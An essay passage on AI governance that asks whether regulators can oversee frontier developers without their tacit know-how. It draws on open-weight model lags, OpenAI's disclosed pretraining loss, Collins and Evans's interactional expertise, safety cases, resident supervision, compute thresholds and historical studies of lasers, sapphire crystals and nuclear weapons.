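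Models from the same company differ in efficiency almost as much as the most and least efficient companies do. Among the main developers, models at the 90th percentile turned computation into test scores 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th, after adjusting for date and maker. On a mathematics test the ratio was 186. Some of this spread is deliberate, since a company may build one model for coding and another for general use, and some comes from errors in estimating computation. But Mertens and colleagues also suggest that training outcomes are uncertain. To the extent they are right, even experienced engineers often cannot predict how well a model will turn out, so an inspector who can't either is less far behind them than she might think.

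Company know-how did make a clear difference to small models. Among the main developers, the computation needed to score 15% fell 50-fold over the period, and company effects contributed about as much to this as shared progress did. This adds to the case against relying on computation thresholds.

The data stop in March 2025, and reinforcement learning has mattered a great deal since then. Mertens and colleagues also left out reasoning models because they could not count the computation these models use while answering. When they included the ten they had found, frontier progress depended less on scale, though scale was still the largest factor. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. An equation that counts parameters and pretraining tokens would treat the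 two models as nearly identical and attribute most of the 22-point difference to an unexplained model effect. The technique behind that difference was one of the secrets Shlegeris concedes.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

If the closed companies' secrets were both important and lasting, developers without them should have fallen far behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured each major open-weight model's lag as the time between a publicly available closed model first reaching the same score on an index of many benchmarks and the open model's weights becoming public.

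Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December, no better model had replaced it, and the gap had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on release. Most earlier flagships, such as DeepSeek-R1 at 130 days, fell in the same range.

Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind since January 2026. Mozilla estimated about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can finish. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also from Epoch AI, Barry puts the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on tests whose questions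 are public and eight to ten on tests whose questions are private. This difference suggests that some open-weight developers had trained on the public questions or very similar ones.

The estimated gap depends a lot on the choice of test. On Raschka's index, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024, which would make it equal to the best closed model of that May. OpenAI released GPT-4o that month, but SemiAnalysis, a research firm that uses its own set of benchmarks for each era, thinks no open-weight model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 in December 2024.

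All these lags are also counted from the day a closed model was released, and as Raschka notes, the company may have had the model's abilities for some time by then. DeepSeek-R1's lag of 130 days, for example, is counted from OpenAI's release of o1 in September 2024. But Shlegeris dates OpenAI's early version of o1 to November 2023 at the latest, so DeepSeek was at least 14 months behind what OpenAI's own staff had seen.

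Distillation, or training on another model's answers, also makes the lag look smaller, because a developer can copy much of what a closed model does without learning how it was made. Shlegeris acknowledges in a footnote that open-weight developers probably relied on distillation substantially, so their algorithms are further behind than their scores.

Even after accounting for all this, the gap is months, perhaps a year or so. That is strong evidence against the idea that a few companies have indispensable secrets. Moonshot did not have OpenAI's data recipe or Anthropic's training logs, yet it produced a model that would have been the best in the world a few months earlier.

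But Moonshot's engineers did it by training several generations of models, running their own ablations, watching their own loss curves and making their own mistakes. If much of the knowledge is tacit and people gain it by doing the work, we would expect companies that do the work to catch up and a regulator who doesn't to stay behind. The short open-weight lag is therefore evidence that the companies' secrets are less important than they may claim, but not that a regulator could acquire the know-how by reading.

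Know-how may spread slowly even between experts. In a 2026 entry on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's sped up by about as much only in late 2025. He suggests this may have been the same gain from reinforcement learning, arriving later. If so, a frontier developer with plenty of money, chips and informal news from other labs took about a year to get the full benefit of a technique everybody knew existed. However, DeepSeek's quick success with R1 is evidence that know-how can spread faster, and Anthropic may simply have had other priorities.

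### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gives the pretraining loss of the company's models going back to GPT-3.5. Outsiders had previously only been able to guess these figures. Pachocki wants companies to use loss as a shared measure of progress and to agree on safety limits based on it.

The measure he uses is log-perplexity, which Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities a model assigns to each word in a text it has not seen, given the words before it. For example, the model is given "I really like" and assigns a probability to "chocolate". A lower score is better. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) relays OpenAI's figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for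 GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These correspond to typical probabilities for the correct next token of 37%, 40% and 47%.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast, from February 2026. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4 with nearly the same loss, so OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from post-training.

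OpenAI measured loss on a small set of text drawn from its own code, and nobody else can use that text to check the result. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which affects the numbers. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

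This record was concealed knowledge, not tacit knowledge. OpenAI already had the numbers and needed only one blog post to publish them. Pachocki says the company hesitated because they show competitors where it stands. Within two weeks, Anthropic's chief science officer published his own company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) and remarked that labs rarely share such data. Disclosure can therefore close part of the gap quickly once a company wants it to.

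It is less clear how much outsiders had been missing. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a series of notes on the forum LessWrong, argues that the jump fits what people outside already knew. It was common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model that came out of the recovery, around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI solved its problems, applied the accumulated research and then used computing power it had been unable to use before. A well-connected outsider could have worked most of this out, which supports Shlegeris's view.

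The same account is evidence against the idea that frontier models are mostly a matter of computation. If gw is right, OpenAI had the chips, the money and some of the most experienced engineers in the world, and for two years it could not get worthwhile results from a larger pretraining run. More computation would not have supplied what it was missing. That may have been a set of fixes that anyone could quickly write down, or judgement that the team acquired by failing repeatedly. The published numbers are consistent with both.

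The record also changes how much a delay of 2.5 months matters. Shlegeris warned that more happens in each month when progress is fast. OpenAI's loss fell by less than 0.005 in 2.5 months at the pace of 2022 to 2025, but it falls by about 0.033 at the pace of 2026, a drop that used to take a year and a half. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's chart ends with an internal model well ahead of anything the company has released.

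## The view that overseers need a different expertise

Outsiders may not need to match AI companies' know-how to oversee them. The argument that they do assumes that overseers need the tacit knowledge engineers use to train a model, but many people judge skilled work they could not do. Some sports coaches never played the sport, and scientists review grant applications for experiments they do not know how to run. If regulators could learn to judge training in the same way, their lack of experience doing it would matter much less.

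The sociologists Harry Collins, who studied the sapphire physicists, and Robert Evans have the most developed account of how this works.

### Talking the science without doing it

Collins and Evans distinguish two kinds of expertise in a technical field. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the field's work, such as keeping a large pretraining run going. Interactional expertise is the ability to talk and judge competently within the field, which does not require being able to do its work. Contributory experts normally have both, since they talk to their colleagues, but a few outsiders, such as some specialist journalists, have only the interactional kind.

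Collins came to the distinction over lunch, after years of studying physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, the tiny ripples in space that violent events such as colliding black holes send out. Physics World recounts that he had no physics beyond A-level, the English school-leaving exam, but noticed that he was conversing seamlessly with the physicists. In *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (2016), Collins says he still couldn't make a calculation, contribute to a paper or help build the apparatus.

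The theory behind this, set out in *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015), is that a group needs both practice and talk to develop its understanding of the world, but one person can pick up that understanding from the talk alone. Nobody could have invented the language of tennis without playing tennis, but now that it exists, someone who spends enough time with players can learn to discuss the game as they do.

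Some of the evidence comes from experiments in which people pretend to belong to a group. Blind people pretending to be sighted do much better than sighted people pretending to be blind, because blind people have spent their lives among sighted people's talk and the reverse is rarely true. Collins, Evans and colleagues (2006), in *Experiments with interactional expertise*, found more generally that people well socialised in a group's language, unlike those poorly socialised in it, were indistinguishable in conversation from people who also shared the group's practices.

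Reading doesn't produce this ability. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of notes on the pair's book *Rethinking Expertise*, describes how they rank lesser kinds of knowledge. The lowest is the sort of fact printed on a beer mat. Next is what people learn from popular accounts, and then what they learn from the field's own papers. People who have read those papers may still not know what specialists in the field consider important. A regulator who had read every system card would be at this third level.

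Collins gives an example of what an outsider would miss. The physicist Joseph Weber had made early claims to have detected gravitational waves, which other physicists rejected. In 1996 he published a paper that seemed to support those claims. Collins asked around and found that nobody else had read it. Physicists no longer took Weber seriously, but an outsider could not have learned this from the paper. As late as 2015, it still passed the automated screening of the main physics preprint server. There must also be AI papers that experts disregard for reasons an outsider could not find in the text, and a regulator would need to know which ones they are.

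An overseer would become fluent in engineers' language by spending a great deal of time with them. From the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, Collins went to nearly every conference and workshop the gravitational-wave physicists held. In an interview for Scientific American's *Scientists Know Better Than You*, he calls immersion in specialists' talk "the only way to keep up with what is at the cutting edge". He and Evans think that this fluency is itself full of tacit knowledge. So in their view oversight still requires tacit knowledge, but of a kind people can get by talking to those who train models instead of training models themselves.

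### The gravitational-wave test

Collins tested himself in the mid-2000s. A gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven technical questions, which Collins and a different physicist in the field answered by email. Nine other gravitational-wave physicists read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was his, and tried to identify it. Seven could not tell, and the other two picked Collins as the physicist.

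The test's rules helped Collins. The questioner could not ask for mathematics or algebra, or about personal matters such as who had supervised the physicist's doctorate. An editor removed obvious signs of style, and the judges had to concentrate on the substance of the answers. Collins and Evans admit all this, and add that he had spent nearly a decade deeply immersed in the field, which most people could never manage. The test also compared him with only one physicist, and only once.

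In 2015, after several years of attending about one meeting a year, Collins tried a more elaborate version of the test. A physics professor set eight new questions, such as what happens to a detector's sensitivity if its laser becomes ten times as powerful. Collins answered them, and so did three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work. Four other gravitational-wave physicists marked the 72 answers in random order, giving each from one to four points. Out of a possible 32, the gravitational-wave physicists averaged 27, Collins 25, the astronomers and astrophysicists 19, and the social scientists 17.

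The other physicists' low score suggests that regulators may need to hire people with more than general scientific competence. One of these physicists had attended the specialists' seminars and sat on committees that reviewed their work, yet the group did little better than two sociologists. If AI is similar, a professor of machine learning who has not spent time with frontier engineers may be less prepared to oversee them than her title suggests.

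Collins also gave the answers to two social scientists who did not know the field. They gave all four groups similar marks, between 17 and 20. An official with no immersion would probably also be unable to tell a real expert from somebody who had read a little and wrote well.

The retest also showed how quickly the skill decays. When asked why engineers might build a future detector underground, Collins was sure the physicists had the answer wrong. He thought the main reason was to escape the gravitational pull of moving air, and that a shallow tunnel would be enough. This had been correct ten years earlier, but physicists had since found the effect to be small and were more worried about ripples in the ground itself. He could correct such mistakes with a phone call, but he had also lost his sense of whose opinion to trust, which he says takes years to acquire. Of the 45 people who emailed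 in the first two days after the first successful detection, he roughly knew 20; a few years earlier he might have known 40. Practice at AI companies changes much faster than gravitational-wave physics, so a supervisor who stopped talking to engineers might be confidently wrong within a year.

### What the test leaves out

Nobody had planted a mistake in the questions for Collins to find, and nobody was trying to mislead him. The judges only decided whether his answers were what a physicist would write. An overseer needs to notice when a fluent insider is wrong or lying, and an outsider who learns to think as the insiders do may learn their mistakes too. Collins's method would not expose those mistakes. He explains in *Are experts right or are they members of expert groups* that when he studies why scientists come to believe something, he deliberately leaves out whether it is true. A sociologist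 can work that way, but an inspector has to judge whether the insiders are right.

The nearest thing to a test of error-catching is an argument Collins had in 2000 with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, an American project that looks for gravitational waves by measuring tiny changes in the length of two 4-kilometre arms. A disaffected LIGO scientist thought the project should do more research on noise, disturbances that can hide a signal, before building the full-size machines. Collins put this to Barish, who replied that a 40-metre prototype had already brought noise down to the level they needed, so the big machines only had to repeat this at a hundred times the length.

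Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a way of getting more light into the arms. It had not, and Barish agreed that the big machines would need more light. When Collins asked whether some kinds of noise could depend on the configuration, Barish said "Of course," but he considered this a technical problem that hard work would solve, and saw no unknown fundamental source of noise.

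Collins had found a real gap in the argument that most educated readers would have missed, but he could not say whether it mattered. He and Evans conclude that interactional expertise is, in nearly every such case, "not a sufficient basis" for the judgement, and that the decision should stay with the scientists who must answer for it. LIGO did detect gravitational waves in 2015, after a major upgrade, so Barish's confidence was reasonable.

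Suppose a developer told a supervisor that a model was safe because an earlier version had passed its safety tests. If she knew the field well, she would ask whether that version had gone through the same reinforcement learning as the final model. If it had not, she could demand new tests, although she could not predict their results. Knowing what to ask is very useful to a regulator, who, unlike Collins, can require the company to find out the answer.

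### Making the developer argue

Safety cases suit somebody with this ability, because the developer has to make the argument and the regulator only has to find the gaps. Safety cases spread through industries such as petrochemicals and transport after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics objected that companies were following design rules without thinking about safety as a whole. Buhl and colleagues describe a reviewer who assumes that the system is unsafe until the developer gives convincing reasons to think otherwise. Their illustrative case defines unacceptable risk as at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people. No test could measure such a small probability directly, so the reviewer has to follow a chain of reasoning and decide which steps to question. She might rerun a few of the company's tests and ask why it chose those ones.

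Outside organisations already do some of this. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions that METR reviewed a pilot report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR also planned regular assessments of each company's overall risk of losing control of its systems.

Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners believe they do. Critics say safety cases give false assurance. In other industries, errors and confirmation bias have crept in where the review body was weak, and Buhl and colleagues cite sources including the official review of the loss of a British military Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. They therefore want regulators to build capable review bodies, if necessary by paying unusually high salaries to attract people from industry. They also suggest that a third party could write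 a "risk case", arguing that the system is dangerous. This would help reviewers who are better at following an argument than at coming up with objections to it.

The method will get harder to apply as models improve. Developers can now often argue that a model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and testers have reasonable methods for checking this. Once a model is capable enough, the developer has to argue that its safeguards will hold or that the model will not misuse its abilities. Buhl and colleagues think that the science for this is immature and that even developers do not understand their models well enough. A reviewer who had never trained a model would be at less of a disadvantage then, because nobody would have the necessary knowledge.

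### Supervisors who stay

A reviewer who sees one document a year will not become fluent. Banking and nuclear regulators permanently assign staff to a company, with broad rights to see documents, attend meetings and question employees. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. American nuclear inspectors have offices at the power plants. Bank supervisors spend most of their time reading reports from the banks, but they also meet staff regularly and can ask how a manager reached a decision. Those conversations are the part of their job most similar to how Collins learned his physics.

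This kind of oversight is expensive, but a government could afford it because only a few companies train frontier models. It might also help with mismatched salience, since a supervisor who is present when engineers argue about a run can hear details that nobody would think to put in a report.

Supervisors may not need to sit in the developers' offices, an arrangement Schuett and colleagues suggested. British bank supervisors mostly work outside the banks, and engineers who train models work on screens, so supervisors could do much of their job remotely. Collins would probably disagree. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), he calls science "essentially a face-to-face activity" and says that remote meetings work reasonably well as long as people already know each other. Supervisors might sensibly begin with a long stay on site.

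### Counting instead of judging

A regulator can also avoid the need for judgement by choosing something she can count. The EU's guidelines on general-purpose models let a developer calculate training computation from its hardware:

computation = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, H is the peak number of operations each chip can perform per second, and U is the average share of that peak it achieved. For example, 10,000 chips with a peak of 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, running for 30 days at 40% of peak, perform about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, or about twice the European threshold. At 19% of peak, the same chips would fall just below it, so U matters, and it comes from the developer's own measurements. *Thomson* (2026) applies the formula to a family of models of that name, whose developers estimated the large model's utilisation from runs of the small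 one. An inspector who knew what utilisation was normal could tell whether such a figure was plausible.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains why counting computation worked for a while. Researchers had found scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss falls as computation and data increase, and loss corresponded reasonably well with useful abilities. A regulator who knew the size of a training run could therefore roughly predict how capable the model would be. She also knew which companies to watch, because only a few could afford the chips.

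Both advantages weaken if companies improve their models by other means. Caputo wrote in early 2025, when leading companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large pretraining runs and were turning to reasoning models. He worried that a model could become much more capable without a matching increase in pretraining, and that smaller companies could reach the frontier, leaving regulators with too many companies to follow.

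His first worry has held up better. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that capabilities had accelerated on three of four measures, and attributed this to reasoning models. Pretraining has since revived, as OpenAI's loss figures show, but this does not solve the problem with the threshold. If gw is right that OpenAI was applying two years of accumulated research, a count of operations would have missed part of the improvement.

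Regulators can fix some of this by counting more of the computation. The *Thomson* developers included reinforcement learning in their total, and even the 32 chips that ran another model to score the answers. The computation that a model uses after training is harder to include. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that the European, American and British thresholds all exclude it. In his example, a developer might train a model with only 10²⁴ operations and match one trained with 10²⁶, by having the smaller model reason for longer or try each problem many times. The smaller model would be well under the European threshold. Ansari still thinks thresholds are useful as a first screen, and a regulator with few staff presumably does too.

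Caputo suggests tracking the main sources of progress instead of every company, or using other triggers, such as training on sensitive biological data. Someone has to know what those sources are and notice when they change. So as the count becomes less informative, regulators again need people who understand what the engineers are doing.

### The price of immersion

The most serious difficulty with interactional expertise is that those people would have to learn from the companies they oversee. In *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, Collins (2016) describes people acquiring expertise through socialisation within expert communities. Socialisation also passes on loyalties and a sense of what is worth worrying about. Collins says of the physicists that he "got to like them and like their project". This did no harm in a sociologist, but a supervisor who came to like a developer's project might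 stop asking whether the developer should go ahead. She might also hope to work there. Standing supervision makes these risks worse because supervisors have a lot of discretion and do much of their work in confidence.

Banking and nuclear regulators have ways to limit the harm when supervisors grow too close to a company. They can move supervisors to another company at least every five years, make them wait before taking a job with a company they supervised, and examine one question at several companies at once. Rotation gives supervisors less time to learn the specialists' language, and Collins took most of a decade to pass as a physicist. This is probably tolerable if supervisors move between AI companies, whose engineers share much of their language. Moving would also let supervisors compare what each company calls routine.

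The best reply to the objection comes from Collins and Evans, who argue that scientists who have reached a conclusion tend to gloss over the remaining uncertainty, as they must in order to act. Someone who understands the field without belonging to it can draw attention to that uncertainty again. They imagine a case in which gravitational waves combined with overhead power lines cause cancer. The physicists would not change their minds about the evidence, but someone with interactional expertise might get them to present their doubts differently to politicians, because an error would then kill people rather than just waste research money. A developer's engineers discount uncertainties in the same way, and a supervisor could ask what they would say if being wrong meant a disaster.

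Collins's dispute with Barish, LIGO's director, is some evidence that this can happen. Collins liked the physicists and still pressed Barish hard. He could do so because he knew the community well enough to have heard from a dissenter, whom a regulator reading official reports might never have met. But a university paid his salary, and he had nothing to lose by displeasing Barish. The reply therefore holds only for supervisors with similar independence.

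Regulators kept at a distance would not be independent either. The social scientists who knew nothing of the field could not tell good answers from poor ones, and officials with as little knowledge would have to believe whichever company expert they spoke to. It seems better to accept some risk that familiarity will lead to capture, and to have someone other than the resident supervisor make the final judgement on important cases.

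### Which expertise for which task

Oversight includes several jobs, and one kind of expert shouldn't be expected to do them all. Testing a model takes contributory expertise, though not in training. Testers have to be good at elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can, and they learn this by testing models. METR does this work from outside the companies, and assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release in November 2025.

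Outsiders can forecast AI progress without much inside knowledge by extending a trend, as long as the trend continues. METR publishes the length of the tasks that AI models can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, used these figures to calculate that the length was growing about tenfold a year. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computation. In November 2026 METR was still reporting a doubling about every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year. Predicting when the trend will change takes a sense of what engineers are about to try, and engineers often guess wrong themselves.

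| Task | Expertise needed | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Counting compute | Almost none beyond arithmetic, given the company's records | The formula is public. Some interactional expertise helps in judging whether the utilisation figure is plausible. |
| Checking a document, such as a safety case | Interactional | The reviewer must notice what the developer left out and know what to ask. Reading alone does not teach this. |
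| Testing a model | Contributory, in testing | A weak tester may underestimate the model. She does not need to have trained one. |
| Judging a training anomaly | Contributory, in training | Interactional expertise is enough to ask good questions about the anomaly, but usually not to decide whether it matters. |
| Forecasting the next model | Little for extending a trend, interactional for predicting a break in it | Public data show the trend, while hints of a change circulate first among engineers. |

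## Whether know-how travels on paper: lasers, sapphire and nuclear weapons

A supervisor who has learned the engineers' language still does much of her work from documents. How much she can learn from them depends on whether the second premise is right that much of the knowledge is tacit and disclosure would not pass it on. Sociologists have studied that question in other fields by finding people who tried to copy a difficult piece of work and asking what they had to work from. The most relevant studies concern a laser, a measurement on sapphire crystals and the atomic bomb.

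### Seven laboratories and a laser

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that ran at atmospheric pressure. Other laboratories had been raising the pressure in their lasers to get more power, but none had got much past half an atmosphere, because at higher pressures the current through the gas tends to collapse into an arc. The Canadians had had a working version since 1968, but it stayed classified for two years. The device was small, the equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler model could make another in a few days.

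Harry Collins, then a master's student, wanted to know how the skill of building the laser spread. It was easy to tell who had the skill. In *Cracking the Crystal in STS* (Fetz and Collins, 2018), an interview about his career, he recalls that a working laser would make whatever you pointed it at smoke or burst into flames.

For the study that became *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins located seven British laboratories in the summer of 1971 that had built the laser or were building it. He used snowball sampling, asking each laboratory to name others. This could miss a laboratory the others didn't know about, and an isolated one that had built the laser from journal articles would have contradicted his conclusion. He therefore sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, checked grant applications to the Science Research Council, and searched for papers that cited the original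 ones. These checks found three, four and one laboratories respectively, all already on his list. He interviewed the staff of all seven in depth, and later those of the five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, though several people had tried. Papers citing the original article were appearing at about thirteen a quarter, but they mostly kept readers informed of what others had done. A member of the Canadian laboratory told him that an article contains enough to prove you have done something but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". One later article was unusually thorough, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. When a team at an American university set out to follow it, they first telephoned its authors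 to check that the tolerances were right.

Every laboratory that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that had a working laser. Collins mapped twelve such links. In four of them, someone moved for a long period, for instance as a visiting fellow or student. Most links followed older relationships. Half came after earlier exchanges about other equipment, and one existed because a scientist had been best man at the wedding of someone at the other laboratory.

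Contact with people who had a working laser did not guarantee success. In Collins's 1974 account, visits often led to a failed attempt, then to more visits and telephone calls. One British group outside his sample built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to work or find out why, and gave up. In 2018 Collins remembered a tidier pattern, "a very clean result", in which everyone whose laser worked had spent time with people who had a working one, and no one whose laser failed had done so.

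Copying a laser was hard partly because the people who had built working ones did not know which features mattered. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory saw that another group's laser worked because of an electrical property of its transformer that everyone considered insignificant at the time. He said he noticed only because of his previous experience. Another developer had four theories of how the lasers worked, "which contradict each other".

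The most striking failure involved the electrodes, the shaped pieces of metal on either side of the gas. One laboratory passed on their shape as equations and gave the impression that machinists had to follow them very precisely. A laboratory that tried to do so could not overcome the difficulties. Another British laboratory made the shape roughly with templates and a file, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that cooperation between the British laboratories would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

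The equations were correct, but they did not say how much error the laser would tolerate. Somebody could have added that in one sentence, if they had known it. The electrodes are therefore good evidence that written instructions fail in practice, but much weaker evidence that they must fail. This looks like the kind of knowledge Collins later called mismatched salience, which people can pass on with more telephone calls.

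Some laboratories also held things back on purpose. Nobody refused a visit, and nearly everyone began the interview by telling Collins that anybody could look around whenever they wanted. But some showed visitors only part of the apparatus. Others answered every question but volunteered nothing, which works because visitors rarely know what to ask. People admitted to this tactic only after Collins asked detailed technical questions. One said, "I've always told the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth." University laboratories were afraid that larger rivals would take their ideas. A government defence laboratory that was well ahead of them had little to fear and helped far more freely, until the number of enquiries became a burden.

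An inspector at an AI company would face the same tactic, and could not easily object to it, since every answer she got would be true. She might learn more than a rival would. One laboratory let Collins see apparatus it had kept from a visiting scientist, and he thought this was probably because he wasn't a competitor. An inspector doesn't compete with an AI company either, though the company has other reasons to be careful about what she sees.

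Every laboratory that passed on the skill had built a working laser. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from somebody who "had all the particulars" but had never built one, and both failed. This fits his later view of interactional expertise. If inspectors need to be able to run training themselves, consultants who have only read about frontier runs probably can't teach them.

Collins did not claim that his case was typical. He thought it was unusually suitable for showing the effect because the work was experimental and the field was so new that hardly anyone had learned the relevant skills as a student. The study cannot separate tacit knowledge from secrets, because someone who visits a laboratory may learn both. Collins also did not rule out building the laser from publications, since a good enough group might reinvent it. The British defence laboratory and a French one had been no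 more than six months behind the Canadians on the more advanced model.

Collins had not heard of tacit knowledge when he did the research. A referee told him that this was his subject, and he put the term into the paper and its title. By 2018 he had mixed feelings about the term, because his was "really a different kind of idea". He thought Polanyi was mainly concerned with personal understanding and instinct, whereas he had been thinking about how a group's way of doing things spreads, much as a language does. The distinction matters to a regulator because a government can acquire one person's instinct by hiring that person, but if the knowledge belongs to a group, a former engineer alone in a government office would gradually fall behind, as Collins did when he stopped going to most of the physicists' meetings.

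### Grease and patience

In the sapphire case, unlike the laser case, the experts eventually did their best to pass on the skill. Physicists wanted to make mirrors for gravitational-wave detectors from a material that, once struck, rings for a very long time. They measure this with the quality factor, or Q, which is higher the more slowly the ringing dies away. A team at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match this, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow got above about 50 million. Some Western physicists doubted the Russian figures. Others could not rule out that the Russians had special crystals developed for the military, and the Russians did nothing to discourage this idea.

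To measure Q, the physicists hang a small crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, set it ringing and watch the vibration decay. Most mistakes drain energy from the crystal and make the result too low. Members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high value. Checkhov left a crystal behind, and the Glasgow group spent three weeks trying 20 ways of hanging it, but never measured a Q above 20 million. When they told him, he looked in the Moscow notebooks and replied that this crystal was not as good as he had said. He came back in 1999 with another. They spent 90 hours in the laboratory in a week and measured a Q of more than 100 million. One of the Glasgow physicists later repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

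Much of what the Glasgow group learned from Checkhov would fit on a page. For most runs he pumped the air out for half as long as they did, because only the final measurement needed the best vacuum. He used very short threads, and fine silk where they had used piano wire. He kept making tiny adjustments for days after the results had settled, whereas they used to accept a figure after a morning. Some of this was in the Russians' book, which included a drawing of a crystal on a very short thread, though a reader could easily have taken it for a rough diagram. The book also mentioned that a fatty film, such as pork fat, was important where the thread touched the crystal.

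The right amount of grease was harder to put into words. Checkhov sometimes greased a thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group copied him, found that only some people had suitable skin, and began recording in the laboratory notebook whose grease they had used. One member of the group could tell by looking at the crystal that a band of grease was a little too thin, but could not say how much would have been right.

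Tacit knowledge does not explain the whole twenty-year delay, though Collins blames it for "at least some" of it. Western groups had been trying for only some of those years, and they had few ties with Russian scientists. In July 1999 an Australian group reported repeating the result independently, using tungsten wire. Personal contact was probably the quickest route to the measurement, but it was not the only one.

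The Glasgow group came to trust the Russian result before they had seen any direct evidence for it. Watching Checkhov work had convinced their leader that everything he said would turn out to be right, and this confidence kept the group going through months of failure. They were right to trust him, and they could eventually check the result by making the measurement themselves. A supervisor at an AI company would come to trust careful engineers in the same way, and she would feel just as sure if they were mistaken, but she usually could not repeat the training run to check.

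### Copying the bomb

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi asked in a 1995 article whether written knowledge was enough to make a nuclear weapon, and what would happen to the ability if nobody practised it. The article appears nearly unchanged as a chapter of *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996).

Part of their evidence comes from Los Alamos, the American wartime laboratory. Its physicists understood the science well from the start, and some expected the design to be simple. Edward Teller recalled that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised him not to join because the job would be easy once the country had produced the nuclear material. The first plan called for 18 scientists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

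MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of American weapons laboratories, on unclassified matters only. By then the designers had computer programs of up to a million lines to predict how a weapon would behave. The programs rested on well-established physics, but the designers described them as approximations and adjusted them after full-scale tests. They considered a prediction of a weapon's power pretty good if it was within 25% of the test result. Deciding when to trust a program took judgement, which newcomers learned by working with older designers and having their work reviewed. One interviewee said a newcomer took five years to become useful, and another thought full training could take ten. The United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. One of them had tried to put what he knew into a classified textbook and failed, because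 it was "too dynamic".

The most direct evidence on whether know-how can be passed on in writing comes from attempts to copy the American bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of it in 1945. The Soviet team decided to copy the design and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to create it. Its leader asked for 70 people, and officials asked why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number. More than twenty members of the British mission had worked at Los Alamos, an advantage the Soviet Union lacked. They wrote a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the work, but Britain still took five years and ended up with a different design.

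A second American laboratory, Livermore, opened in 1952 with access to Los Alamos's written records, though relations between the two were poor. Its first two tests failed badly, and it had no success until 1955.

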